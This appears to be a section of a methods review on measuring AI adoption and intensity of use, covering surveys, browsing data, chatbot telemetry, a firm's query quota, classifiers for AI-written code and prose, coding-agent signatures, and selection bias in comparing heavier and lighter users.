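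People may also underreport their use of AI because they think it looks bad, according to evidence cited in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (Blank, Schubert and Zhang, 2026). Employees who use a private chatbot account against company rules have a further reason to underreport, while those whose managers often praise AI have a reason to exaggerate, so the direction of the error can differ between workplaces. Other people use AI without knowing it, or without thinking of it as AI, when it is built into a spelling checker or an email program.

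Bick, Blandin and Deming found that the order of their survey questions affected how much use people reported. They used to ask people first whether they had heard of generative AI, and asked about use only if the answer was yes. In August 2025 they asked a randomly chosen group about use first. With the old order, 79.6% said they had heard of generative AI, compared with 88.4% with the new order, which also produced higher reported use. They suspect that some people had denied hearing of it to avoid further questions. Correcting for this raised their 2024 estimates of use by 5 to 6 percentage points. That is large compared with the growth in the share of workers using AI for their jobs, which rose by only about 12 points between August 2024 and May 2026.

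### Widespread but shallow

National rates of AI use give little information about what people use it for. In *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation, taken from O*NET, a US government database. Workers marked the tasks they did, then those they regularly used AI for. The table combines figures from the paper and Equitable Growth's summary, also titled *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026).

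| Share of workers who use AI | Share of occupations | Share of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Above 20% | More than 80% | More than 40% |
| Above 50% | 40% | Less than 3% |
| Above 70% | 16% | None |

Bick and colleagues call this pattern "widespread but shallow". Almost every occupation has some workers who use AI, but for most tasks, most of the people doing them do not use it. Even in occupations where nearly everyone uses AI, people use it for different parts of the job. The task a person was doing accounts for only 11% of the variation in whether they used AI for it. The task and the person together account for 44%, because some people use AI for many of their tasks and others for hardly any.

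"Shallow" refers here to the share of people who use AI for a task, which is a form of take-up, and not to how much each person uses it. Two analysts who regularly use AI for research reports give the same answer even if one has it draft every page and the other asks it only for a title.

### Why surveys and chat logs disagree about tasks

AI companies can study the same question by having software sort conversations into tasks. Bick and colleagues compared their results with logs from ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. To see what such logs measure, they write the number of chats about task t as a product:

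Cₜ = ωₜ × aₜ × nₜ

Here ωₜ is the task's share of all work, aₜ is the share of the people doing the task who use AI for it, and nₜ is the number of chats they need each time they do it. Suppose that writing letters and checking contracts each make up a tenth of all work. Half of the people who write letters use AI for it, and they need one chat per letter. A tenth of the people who check contracts use AI for it, and they need ten chats per contract. Checking contracts accounts for twice as many chats as writing letters, although only a fifth as many people use AI for it.

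Companies also define a chat differently. OpenAI's researchers counted each message separately, while Anthropic's counted a whole conversation as one chat. A user who asks for a letter and then sends nine messages requesting revisions would add ten chats to the first dataset and one to the second.

Across 332 types of task, the correlation between the survey and the logs was 0.11 for ChatGPT, 0.34 for Claude and 0.10 for Copilot, where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Correlations between the logs themselves were little higher, ranging from 0.08 to 0.38. Much of the disagreement comes from a few broad categories. The software classified 15.1% of ChatGPT messages as editing written materials, but editing made up only 0.1% of AI-assisted tasks in the survey. O*NET lists editing as a task only for occupations held by 2.4% of workers. When a lawyer edits a brief, O*NET counts that as part of drafting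 legal documents, but the software that sorts the messages has no information that the user is a lawyer.

Grouping the tasks into 37 broader categories raised the correlation with the survey to 0.54 for both ChatGPT and Claude, but only to 0.21 for Copilot. Differences between each company's users and the general workforce may explain part of the remaining mismatch. The survey is also incomplete, since it covers only the ten tasks shown to each person. It is still the better source for comparing how many people in different occupations use AI, because chat logs contain no data on people who do not use the tool.

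### Browsing records

Blank and colleagues used browsing records from Comscore instead of relying on memory. Comscore gives households free software and other incentives to let it track their browsing. The data cover more than 200,000 American households from 2021 to 2024. By the last quarter of 2024, 16.3% of households had visited ChatGPT at least once, up from 9.3% a year earlier. ChatGPT accounted for 0.40% of all browsing time.

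Surveys from the same period found about twice that rate. Bick, Blandin and Deming found that 32.3% of adults aged 18 to 64 used ChatGPT in August and November 2024. In the second company's survey that December, 34.1% of adults aged 20 to 64 said they used it.

The difference in units makes the gap more surprising. A household counts as a user if anyone at home has used ChatGPT on the tracked computer. If each adult in a two-adult household had an independent 32% chance of using it, 54% of those households would contain a user. The browsing figure also includes anyone who visited the site even once, which should raise it further.

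Coverage must therefore explain much of the gap between the browsing data and surveys. Comscore's records exclude mobile phones, and Blank and colleagues excluded computers owned by employers, so someone who uses ChatGPT only on a phone and a work computer looks like a non-user. Age also contributes, because the browsing data include households headed by people over 64, but it can't explain the whole gap. Stanford Report's *Younger, wealthier households are pulling ahead on AI's benefits* gives a rate of only 24% for households headed by someone aged 34 or younger, which is still below the survey average for all working-age adults.

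The gap might arise partly because people exaggerate their use in surveys, and partly because online panels attract people who like technology. Panels are unlikely to be the main explanation, since Bick and colleagues report ChatGPT figures close to those from a survey that recruited people from randomly chosen postal addresses. Blank and colleagues call their own figure a lower bound. The best way to explain the gap would be to survey people whose phones and computers researchers can also track.

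Devices missing from the browsing records can also bias estimates of ChatGPT's effects. Blank and colleagues estimate that adopting ChatGPT increased leisure browsing on home computers by about 150 log points, or a factor of 4.5. Their instrument is the share of a household's 2021 browsing on sites whose functions ChatGPT could later perform. If such browsing habits also led people to use ChatGPT on their phones, the records understate the instrument's effect on adoption (the first stage), which makes the estimate too large. For example, if the records included only half of the additional users and all users responded alike, the true effect would be 75 log points, or roughly a doubling.

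Browsing records are more useful for studying change. They show what the same household did before and after ChatGPT appeared, and which sites people visited just before and after using it. People could not recall these details accurately in a survey. But time on the site is only a rough measure of intensity, because a page can stay open while someone reads, thinks or does something else.

### What the tools' own logs count

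*Telemetry* is data that software automatically records about what users do. It does not depend on users' memory and can cover every day of a long study, but researchers still have to choose what to count.

An *active day* is a day on which a person used the tool at least once. Like the active weeks counted in the Microsoft 365 Copilot experiment, active days do not show how much the person used the tool in each period. Message counts capture more of the difference between light and heavy users, but someone who writes one careful request may get more from the tool than someone who needs fifteen attempts. Counts of *accepted suggestions* are common for tools that propose code or replies. They come closer to measuring AI's part in the work, but they leave out suggestions that a person learns from without accepting, as the Alibaba trial showed, and include suggestions that a person accepts and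 later deletes.

*Tokens* are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that a language model processes and generates. A token count measures the amount of text, so a long answer that nobody reads adds more to it than a one-line answer that solves the problem.

Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *How Organizations Use AI*, had several of these measures for ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT that OpenAI sells to large organisations. All five researchers worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors. They studied who used the tool separately from how much those people used it. The two are related by simple arithmetic:

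messages per employee = (active users ÷ employees) × (messages ÷ active users)

The first factor is the share of people who used the tool in a given week, and the second is how intensively those people used it. Chatterji and colleagues studied 1,764 organisations six months after each adopted ChatGPT Enterprise. In the average organisation, early-career workers and trainees made up about 7% of weekly active users, while managers and directors made up about 24%. But early-career workers sent eight to nine more messages a week than the average active user in the same firm, and managers and executives sent fewer than average.

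The data do not show whether junior staff rely on AI more than their managers do, because the researchers did not know how many people the firms employed in each role. In a hypothetical firm with 100 trainees and 100 managers, 20 trainees might use ChatGPT and send 30 messages a week each, while 60 managers use it and send 20 each. Trainees who use it send more messages than managers who use it, but averaged over all staff in each role, trainees send six messages a week and managers send twelve.

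The same distinction applies to tasks. Many people used ChatGPT Enterprise for topic overviews, market research or legal questions, but these uses made up a fairly small share of messages. Writing documentation, technical work and drafting messages accounted for much more.

Growth figures also depend on the unit of measurement. The number of tokens that ChatGPT Enterprise produced rose sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026, and nearly fourfold among organisations that had joined by June 2025. The second figure is a better measure of how much use grew within organisations because it excludes new customers. But the token count would rise if more employees used the tool, if each employee sent more messages or if answers got longer, and the total alone doesn't show how much each contributed.

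### Use that one tool's log cannot record

Chatterji and colleagues had data only on activity in each organisation's ChatGPT Enterprise account. Their data excluded employees' personal ChatGPT accounts, assistants from other companies, and ChatGPT bought under a different plan. The researchers warn that firms they classify as non-adopters may use other AI products.

The missing use is unlikely to be small. In the 2024 surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming, 32.3% of adults used ChatGPT, 19.0% used Google's Gemini, and 15.8% used AI built into other software. The shares for all the products on the list add up to about 93%, but only about 45% of adults used any generative AI, so the average user named about two products.

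A log of one tool can also show use falling when total use of AI is steady or rising. If a firm buys a second assistant and half the staff switch to it, the first tool's log shows a steep fall, though the staff may be using AI as much as before. Researchers who have logs should therefore still ask people which other AI tools they use, including people in a trial's control group.

### When one instruction starts hours of work

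Message counts were a reasonable measure of use when each message produced one answer. They work less well for AI *agents*, which carry out a series of steps on their own, such as reading files, writing code, running tests and correcting mistakes. One programmer might send 60 messages in a morning to get help with individual lines of code. Another might send one instruction and get back a finished feature after an agent has worked for three hours. Measured by messages, the first programmer uses AI sixty times as much as the second.

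Counting tokens would probably reverse the ranking, since an agent produces a great deal of text as it works. But both the token count and the running time would also be high for an agent that spent an hour repeating the same failed test. Survey answers do not solve the problem either, because respondents to the Real-Time Population Survey report time spent *actively* using AI, and the second programmer may have spent five minutes on the instruction and the rest of the morning in meetings.

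This probably had little effect on the results for ChatGPT Enterprise. Its token counts include Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but Chatterji and colleagues found that other tools produced the overwhelming majority of tokens during their study. Messages per person is a poor measure for comparing an office that uses chatbots with one that uses agents. Where agents do more of the work, researchers would do better to count the jobs that people hand over and check how many of the results they keep.

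### When a firm sets a target for use

Logs can also mislead when people know their use is being counted. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied a large medical-device company in China that opened an internal AI assistant to about 5,000 office, sales and technical staff in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then required everybody to submit at least 200 queries a month. It warned people the first time they missed the target and fined them 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, if they missed it repeatedly.

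The target got more people to try the assistant. By the end of June, 59.1% of staff had used it at least once, but the rest had not, despite the threat of fines. Among the people who used it in a given month, 12% submitted exactly 200 queries, and 95% submitted no more than 220. Each workday in the first half of the month accounted for about 3% of the month's queries, compared with 7 to 8% for each of the last few workdays.

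Gong and colleagues also had the text of every query. They counted a query as repeated if it exactly matched one that the same person had sent earlier that month, and used a language model to classify whether queries were related to work. On a sample of 1,000 queries, the model's classifications agreed closely with those of human readers. They found that 31% of queries were repeated or off-task. The true share of pointless queries could be higher, because these methods would miss repeated queries with even one word changed and work questions that nobody needed answered. It could also be lower, since people sometimes repeat a question in the hope of a better answer.

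In July, after complaints that the target took too much time, headquarters lowered it to 100. Nineteen branches switched immediately, others waited, and 15 kept the old target until at least the end of the year because the memo left its status unclear. Gong and colleagues compared how use changed in branches that had switched and branches that had not. The timing of the switch was not random, but use had followed similar trends in both groups beforehand.

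| Outcome, per employee per month | Effect of the lower target (standard error) |
|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 (5.8) |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 (3.1) |
| Other work-related queries | −2.7 (4.6) |
| Sales, among sales staff | +7% (3) |

The log recorded a 30% fall in AI use, but about 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task. The estimate for other work-related queries is less certain, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of about 12 a month to a gain of about 6, so the lower target may have reduced useful queries too. The increase in sales is also uncertain, with an interval from about 1% to 14%, and comes from only eight branches. Sales may have risen because staff no longer spent time filling a quota, because they used the assistant better, or both.

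People still aimed for the target after it fell from 200 queries to 100. The spike in the data moved to 100, with 11% of users submitting exactly that many. But 25% submitted more than 110, and the share of repeated or off-task queries fell to 18%. The lower target let query counts vary more with how much people wanted to use the assistant.

In the monthly totals alone, this company's employees would have looked like very similar users, although some were asking about customers' records and others were sending the same question again and again. The totals would still have looked suspicious, because ordinary work does not lead hundreds of people to send exactly 200 queries. Before treating a count from workplace logs as a measure of intensity, researchers should check for such spikes and for surges ahead of a deadline.

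### Choosing a measure

The table sets out the main options. "Suitable use" assumes that people have no particular reason to inflate or hide their use.

| Measure | Unit | Blind spots | Suitable use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey: ever used | Person | People who have stopped; how much people use AI | How far AI has spread |
| Survey: used last week | Person and week | People who use AI in some weeks only; concealed or unnoticed use | Current take-up across all tools |
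| Survey: days and time per day | Share of work hours, within wide bounds | Errors of memory; agents working unattended | Trends in average intensity |
| Survey: use by task | Worker and task | Tasks not on the list; how much people use AI for each task | Comparing occupations and tasks |
| Browsing records | Visits and seconds on a household computer | Phones, apps and work computers | Changes in the same household over time |
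| Log: active days or weeks | Person and day or week | Amount of use within the period; other tools | Whether people keep using a tool |
| Log: messages | Message or conversation | Value of each message; work by agents; other tools | Comparing chatbot users who do similar work |
| Log: accepted suggestions | Suggestion | Suggestions read but not accepted; later deletions | Tools that propose code or replies |
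| Log: tokens | Piece of text | Whether anyone used the text; differences between models | Computing demand and the volume of AI output |

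## Detecting AI use in the finished work

Surveys rely on people's memories, and a log covers only the tool that produced it. Researchers can avoid both problems by looking for signs of AI in what people produce. This method measures AI's share of the output, not how often a person uses AI.

Programming suits the approach better than most work because open-source developers publish their code, and GitHub, the largest host of such code, keeps a dated record of every change.

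### Teaching a classifier to recognise AI code

Daniotti and colleagues used this record to estimate how much Python code AI wrote between 2019 and 2024. They studied 160,097 developers, of whom 100,097 were in the United States and 60,000 were drawn at random from China, France, Germany, India and Russia. The developers made about 31 million *commits* (saved sets of changes to a project's code). The researchers extracted 5 million *functions* (self-contained blocks of code that each do one job) from these commits.

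To train a classifier, they needed functions whose origin they knew. They built the training data in three steps:

1. They collected Python functions from 2018, before any AI model could write useful code. Because programming styles change, they added human-written functions from test collections for 2022 and 2024.
2. They had one language model describe each function in English, including what goes into it and what comes out.
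3. They gave only the description to a second model, which wrote a new function from it.

Each human function therefore has an AI counterpart that does the same job. Without this matching, if the human examples were mostly games and the AI examples mostly websites, for instance, the classifier might have learned to tell games from websites instead of human code from AI code. Using two models also kept the AI version from resembling the original too closely.

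Daniotti and colleagues built their classifier on GraphCodeBERT, an existing language model for code that turns a function into a list of numbers reflecting the words in the function, its comments and how data moves between its variables. They trained the model further on four fifths of their examples and tested it on the rest. Its AUC was 0.96, which means it would score a randomly chosen AI-written function higher than a randomly chosen human-written one 96% of the time.

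### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

Even a good classifier flags some human code and misses some AI code, so the share of functions it flags is usually not the share that AI wrote. Let *y* be the true AI share and *d* the share flagged. The *true-positive rate*, *t*, is the share of AI functions that the classifier flags, and the *false-positive rate*, *f*, is the share of human functions that it flags. The flagged functions come from both groups:

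d = t × y + f × (1 − y)

Solving for *y* gives the correction that Daniotti and colleagues used:

y = (d − f) ÷ (t − f)

If a classifier flags 30% of all functions, 8% of human-written functions and 90% of AI-written functions, the estimated AI share is (0.30 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) = 0.22 ÷ 0.82, or about 27%. Out of 1,000 functions, AI would have written about 268. The classifier would flag about 241 of those and 59 of the 732 human-written functions, for a total of 300, which matches the 30% flagged.

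The correction matters most when AI use is rare. This classifier would have flagged 8% of functions from 2019, although AI had written none of them, and the formula corrects that 8% to zero.

Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, a summary from the researchers' institute, reports that AI wrote an estimated 29% of new Python functions in the United States by the end of 2024, up from about 5% in 2022. The shares for other countries were 24% in France, 23% in Germany, 20% in India, 15% in Russia and 12% in China. The Chinese figure is the least certain because many Chinese programmers use Gitee instead of GitHub. The US share rose sharply after the releases of GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and GPT-4, which is good evidence that the classifier used for these estimates detects AI rather than just a gradual change in programming style.

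### A usage rate for each developer

A national average can't show whether AI makes anyone more productive, so the researchers also estimated each developer's intensity of use. In the preprint, they sorted each developer's functions by date, averaged the classifier's results over eight functions at a time, and applied the correction. They then gave each commit the rate from the nearest group of eight.

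Eight functions give only a very rough estimate of a developer's AI share. With the error rates in the example above, and each function counted as simply flagged or not, one more flagged function raises the estimate by 15 percentage points. If AI writes 29% of her code, the estimate has a standard error of about 20 points. The formula can also give impossible values, from −10% when the classifier flags none of the eight to 112% when it flags all of them. For a sample of 100,000 functions, the standard error would be about 0.2 points, so the same classifier can estimate a country's AI share much more precisely than an individual's.

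Averages for large groups of developers are also fairly reliable. AI wrote 37% of new GitHub users' code and 27% of the most experienced users' code. The share did not differ between men and women, whom the researchers identified from first names.

### Linking use to output

To see whether developers produce more when they use more AI, Daniotti and colleagues counted each person's commits in every quarter and fitted a *fixed-effects regression*:

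log(commits + 1) = β × AI share + developer effect + quarter effect + error

The developer effect controls for anything about a person that stays the same, such as talent, and the quarter effect controls for anything that changes for everyone at once, such as a holiday season. β then measures how changes in a person's AI share relate to changes in that person's output.

Suppose Emil writes none of his code with AI in one quarter and half of it with AI in the next, and his commits rise from 40 to 46, or 15%. Over the same two quarters, Farah uses no AI, and her commits rise from 100 to 108, or 8%. Comparing only their second-quarter commits would make AI look harmful, since Farah makes more than twice as many as Emil. Comparing their changes suggests that AI raised Emil's output by about 7%.

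In the *Science* article, going from no AI-written code to a 29% share is associated with 3.6% more commits. If the relationship is the same at every level of use, having AI write all the code would mean about 13% more commits. That is half the 26% increase that the three trials of GitHub Copilot found among developers who used it, though those trials counted pull requests rather than commits and their estimate was imprecise.

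The whole association comes from senior developers, whose commits rise by 6.2% at a 29% AI share. Developers who used that much AI also added 2.7% more combinations of software libraries that were new to them, which the researchers treat as a sign of experimentation. They found no statistically significant effect on output for early-career developers, even though this group had the highest AI share. Daniotti puts it more strongly in the institute's summary, "Beginners hardly benefit at all", but the estimate may be too noisy to reveal a modest gain.

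### The placebo test

The classifier might label some human code, such as very tidy code, as AI code. If developers also write tidier code in their more productive quarters, the estimated effect of AI would include a productivity difference that AI did not cause.

Daniotti and colleagues checked for this in the preprint by running the same regression on data from before 2022. Almost everything the classifier flagged in those years was a false positive, so its results should not predict output. For commits, the estimate of β was −0.108 (standard error 0.086), compared with +0.073 for the whole period. The 95% confidence interval for the earlier years runs from about −0.28 to +0.06, which just excludes the whole-period estimate. The earlier years weren't entirely free of AI, since GitHub released a technical preview of Copilot in June 2021 (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026, *Vibe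 Coding*), but few people can have used it.

The test gives some reassurance about the classifier but doesn't rule out other reasons AI use and output might rise together. A developer who starts an exciting new project in 2023 may both write more code and try more AI. Fixed effects don't remove this kind of selection into heavy use, because the developer's circumstances changed.

### Why noise shrinks the estimate

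Random errors in each developer's AI share cause a different problem. Some people whose measured share goes up from one quarter to the next have not changed how they work, and their output doesn't change either. Mixing them with people who really did use more AI makes the effect look smaller. Statisticians call this pull towards zero *attenuation*. In a simple regression, its size is

estimated effect = true effect × V(use) ÷ [V(use) + V(error)]

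where V(use) is the variance of true use and V(error) is the variance of the measurement error. If true shares have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points and the errors do too, the estimate is half the true effect. Averaging over 20 functions instead of eight would cut the error to about 13 points and bring the estimate up to 71% of the true effect. Fixed effects tend to make attenuation worse, because they remove the stable differences between developers, which are real, and leave the noise.

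Correcting for misclassification makes a developer's estimated share of AI-written functions right on average, but each estimate still contains random error from the particular functions the classifier got wrong.

In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues tested for attenuation by repeating the regression with groups of different sizes, up to 20 functions. The estimated effects grew with group size, as the formula predicts. They used the same developers each time, so the growth did not come from dropping less active people. They still chose groups of eight for their main results, because 20 functions can span a long period and blur when someone began using AI.

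The researchers conclude that their published effects are probably lower bounds. That is reasonable if only measurement error is considered. But if busy developers use more AI, this biases the estimate upward, and nobody knows which error is larger. The *Science* article mostly describes associations, but its abstract says that output "consequently increased" by 3.6%. The preprint's wording is the better guide: "our estimation design is not optimized for identifying causal effects".

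### Two versions and a dollar value

The preprint of June 2025 still circulates, and its figures differ from those in *Science*.

| | Preprint, June 2025 | *Science*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | About 200,000 | 160,097 |
| Commits | 80 million | Over 30 million |
| AI share of US functions, end of 2024 | 30.1% | 29% |
| AI share, newest and most experienced US developers | 41% and 28% | 37% and 27% |
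| Increase in commits at the US share | 2.4% | 3.6% |
| Increase by experience | Not reported | 6.2% for senior developers, none detected for early-career developers |
| US wages for coding, per year | $400–600 billion | $637–1,063 billion |
| Value of AI-assisted coding, per year | $9.6–14.4 billion | $23–38 billion |

The estimated AI share hardly changed, but the dollar value more than doubled because it is calculated by multiplying the increase in commits by US spending on coding, and both numbers rose. The researchers estimated the spending from wage data and surveys of work tasks in about 900 occupations.

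The valuation requires two large assumptions. The first is that what holds for open-source Python holds for all code. If AI raised output only in Python, the value would fall to $4–6 billion. The second is that an extra commit is worth as much as any other, though a commit can be anything from a corrected typo to a new feature, and the researchers did not measure quality. When they instead use the larger effects found in experiments, they get $38–167 billion. The estimates therefore range from $4 billion to $167 billion, which shows little more than that the benefit was probably in the billions.

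### Agents that sign their work

Since 2025, coding agents have given researchers another way to find AI code. Many agents leave a trace in a project's records, so nobody has to judge from the code itself. Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched more than 180 million repositories, the folders in which projects keep their code and its history, for four kinds of trace:

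- **Bot accounts**, when an agent commits under its own name.
- **Messages**, when a commit carries a line such as "Generated with Claude Code".
- **Author names**, when the developer's name has a tool's name added to it.
- **Configuration files**, which hold a project's instructions for an agent. These show that someone set the agent up but not how much anyone used it.

Searching for only one sign of AI use misses a great deal. Of the 850,157 commits by Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that had been identified by October 2025, a search for its bot account alone would have found 28,154, or 3.3%.

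Where researchers look also matters. Khosravani and Mockus compared their counts of commits with another team's count of agent-written pull requests.

| Agent | Pull requests, Dec 2024 to July 2025 | Commits, to October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 814,522 | 843 |
| GitHub Copilot | 50,447 | 1,127,201 |
| Cursor | 32,941 | 0 |
| Devin | 29,744 | 215,998 |
| Claude Code | 5,137 | 850,157 |

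The difference in periods can't explain gaps this large. Codex mostly submits pull requests, and projects often merge an accepted request as a single commit that no longer names the agent. Claude Code usually commits directly and is named in the commit. A researcher who counted only pull requests would therefore find almost no use of Claude Code, and one who counted only commits would find almost no use of Codex.

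Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Much?*, studied 128,018 established GitHub projects, each with at least 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity. By 21 February 2026, at least 22.2% showed signs of a coding agent. The researchers also estimated how many such projects they had missed. Only 61% of the projects with an agent's configuration files also had commits or pull requests traceable to an agent. If they had likewise detected only 61% of the agent-using projects without such files, then there would be about 21,220 of them, rather than the 12,951 found from commits alone (12,951 ÷ 0.61). Adding the 15,467 projects with files brings the total to 28.7% of the sample. The researchers admit this is a rough guess, because projects without files may differ in other ways.

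Both percentages measure adoption by projects, and intensity of use was much lower. In the median project with traceable commits, agents had helped with 6.7% of commits since the project adopted them. However, the share was above 20% in nearly a quarter of the projects with both configuration files and traceable commits.

All these shares are too low by an unknown amount, because developers can turn signatures off, or let an agent write the code and then commit it themselves. Signatures are also risky for comparing individuals, because a developer who turned them off looks like someone who never uses an agent. Robbes and colleagues found that projects about AI were especially likely to have configuration files but did not have more signed commits than other projects. They suspect that people who know agents well are more likely to change the settings.

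Developers sometimes credit AI in a code comment, such as "generated by ChatGPT". Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, searched GitHub for these comments up to the end of 2025. Their keyword search found 44,616 files, and 19,816 files from 12,749 commits remained after they removed those whose comments meant something else. That is far too few to estimate AI's share of code, since most people never write such comments. But the files could be very useful for testing a classifier, because they contain AI code from real projects rather than code that researchers generated for the test.

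### What an older classifier misses

An agent's signature stays readable when the model behind the agent changes, but a classifier learns what AI code looked like when it was trained. In the preprint, Daniotti and colleagues list GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini as the models that wrote their AI examples, but programmers have long since moved on to other models.

The researchers tested their classifier on later models. Their data archive, *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), lists Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4.1 and o3, as well as code from real conversations with ChatGPT. They report that the classifier still worked on newer models and real conversations, with "somewhat lower accuracy", and that it improved when trained on code from the newer models. This supports their estimate for the end of 2024, but it is much weaker evidence about code from late 2026, when agents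 write whole features and may copy the style of the project they are working on.

Other detectors have become unreliable over time. Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, tested three detectors on human code and on code from seven AI models. Two of them gave nearly every sample the same label and were right half the time, no better than chance. One of the two was GPTSniffer, whose design Daniotti and colleagues adapted. Their version uses a newer underlying model and different training data, so it may not fail in the same way, but the result suggests that any such detector needs retesting if it is used for years.

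*AICD Bench* (2026), a test with 2 million samples from 77 code generators, found that AI detectors did especially badly on code that people and AI had written together. Much everyday code is written this way, because people edit what AI gives them.

If a classifier becomes worse at detecting AI-written code, researchers who use its old error rates can underestimate the growth in AI use. Suppose AI now writes half of all functions, but the classifier catches only 60% of those instead of 90%. With a false-positive rate of 8%, it flags 0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.08 = 34% of all functions. A researcher who still assumes the 90% rate calculates (0.34 − 0.08) ÷ (0.90 − 0.08) = 32%, and reports that AI use has barely grown since the 27% in the earlier example. With the right rate, the formula gives (0.34 − 0.08) ÷ (0.60 − 0.08) = 50%. A weaker classifier can therefore still give the right average, provided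 that researchers keep measuring its error rates on code from current models. The formula fails when the true-positive and false-positive rates are equal, as they are for a detector that flags everything, because it then divides by zero.

An outdated classifier also distorts comparisons between people. Developers who switch to the newest models seem to use less AI than before, even if they use more.

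### AI's share of code in 2026

The abstract of the January 2026 *Science* article says that AI "currently" writes 29% of US Python functions, but the data end in December 2024, before most coding agents existed. The figure is a good estimate for late 2024 and almost certainly too low for today.

Traces show rapid growth since then. Khosravani and Mockus studied projects with at least one commit that they could attribute to AI. In those projects, such commits rose from 1.6% of all commits in December 2025 to 6.7% in March 2026, excluding commits by ordinary bots. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a similar rise across about a thousand repositories, where the share of pull requests that researchers could trace to AI went from 10.3% in the first quarter of 2026 to 16.8% in the second. In the second quarter, those pull requests contained 22.5%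 of all submitted lines of code, because AI contributions tend to be longer. Robbes and colleagues found that the median commit made with an agent's help added 31 lines, compared with 11 for the median commit by a person alone.

These percentages are lower than 29%, but AI's share of code has not fallen. The traces come from agents, so the percentages exclude code that people took from a chatbot or an autocomplete tool. The classifier was designed to catch that code.

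Companies report much higher shares for their own code. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, a 2026 paper on AI's effects on open-source projects, cites Google's statement in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of its new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. By April 2026 Google put the figure at 75%, according to a news report cited in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (2026). *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* also cites Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who spoke of "70, 80, 90 percent" at his company in September 2025. Companies can count every suggestion their engineers accept, including those that leave no trace in a public repository. These figures imply that AI writes most new code at some leading technology companies. In open-source projects it writes at least about a sixth, measured by pull requests, and the true share is probably much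 higher.

### Detecting AI in prose

Reports, emails and letters rarely carry a mark showing that AI was used, so researchers who study prose have to rely on classifiers. The same arithmetic applies as for code, so classifiers are better at estimating the share of texts written with AI in a large collection than at judging whether a single text was.

Suppose AI wrote 100 of a firm's 1,000 reports. A detector catches 90% of the AI reports and wrongly flags 5% of the human ones, so it flags 90 + 45 = 135 reports. A third of the people whose reports it flags did not use AI, and a manager who confronted everyone flagged would make 45 false accusations. But the firm can use the detector's error rates to recover the true share of AI reports, (0.135 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05) = 10%, without knowing which 45 reports were wrongly flagged.

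The calculation works only if the error rates are right for the texts being studied. *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that a standard language model, trained as a detector, matched or beat specialised tools on texts like those in its training data. It performed worse on new topics and on an unfamiliar collection of texts, and training on a wider mix of sources did not fully solve the problem.

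If the detector actually flags 15% of this firm's human-written reports, because their formal style resembles AI's, it will flag 225 reports in total. Using the old 5% rate, the firm would estimate AI's share at 21%, about twice the true figure. Testing more reports would not reduce this error, because it is the same in every batch. The firm can correct it by running the detector on reports from 2021, before ChatGPT. About 15% of those will be flagged, and the firm can use that as the false-positive rate. The estimate is then (0.225 − 0.15) ÷ (0.90 − 0.15) = 10%, as long as people's own writing has not changed much since 2021.

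## Comparing heavier and lighter users

People choose how much to use AI, and whatever leads them to use it a lot may also affect their work, so even a perfect record of each person's use would not show what that use causes. This self-selection can bias an estimate in either direction, whereas random measurement error pulls it towards zero, as in the regression that Daniotti and colleagues ran on open-source developers.

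### Who uses AI heavily, and when

Suppose Grace finishes ten tasks a week and Hugo finishes six, and an AI assistant makes no difference to either. The assistant will appear to help if more able workers like Grace use it more, because heavy users will then finish more tasks than light users, and it will appear to do harm if workers like Hugo use it more. Both patterns occur in practice. At Alibaba, the agents with the lowest customer ratings used the assistant most. Among US public companies that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise, Chatterji and colleagues found more intensive use at firms that already had stronger financial results per employee. Following the same person over time removes this bias as long as the difference in ability is stable.

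Now suppose Grace and Hugo both finish ten tasks a week without AI. Each day of AI use adds one task for Grace and none for Hugo, so Grace uses it four days a week and finishes fourteen, while Hugo doesn't use it. Hugo would still finish ten if he used AI as much as Grace does, but a manager who compares them might expect him to finish fourteen. This is *selection on gains*, in which people who gain more from AI use it more. It makes comparisons of heavier and lighter users overstate what lighter users would gain from using AI more. Following each person over time doesn't remove this problem, because Grace's output does rise with her use.

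People's gains from AI differ enough to affect comparisons of heavier and lighter users. In an experiment reported in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026), people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The gains depended on how well people could draw out, filter and check the model's answers, and those who did this badly gained little or even lost. If people can sense how much they gain, those who gain most will also use AI most.

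The third problem is timing. In the week before a product release, Ines writes code all day, consults the assistant constantly and finishes twelve tasks. The week after, she sits in planning meetings, never opens the assistant and finishes four. Her output is three times as high in the week with AI, but it would have been even if the assistant were useless. This *busy-week problem* usually biases estimates upwards, but it can bias them downwards if people use AI less when they are busy. Alibaba's agents, for example, used their assistant less on days with more chats.

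AI can also inflate counts of output. For example, a programmer who used to put three small corrections into one pull request might submit each separately once AI can write the descriptions in seconds. His pull request count would triple even though he made the same corrections, so using that count to measure output would overstate AI's effect.

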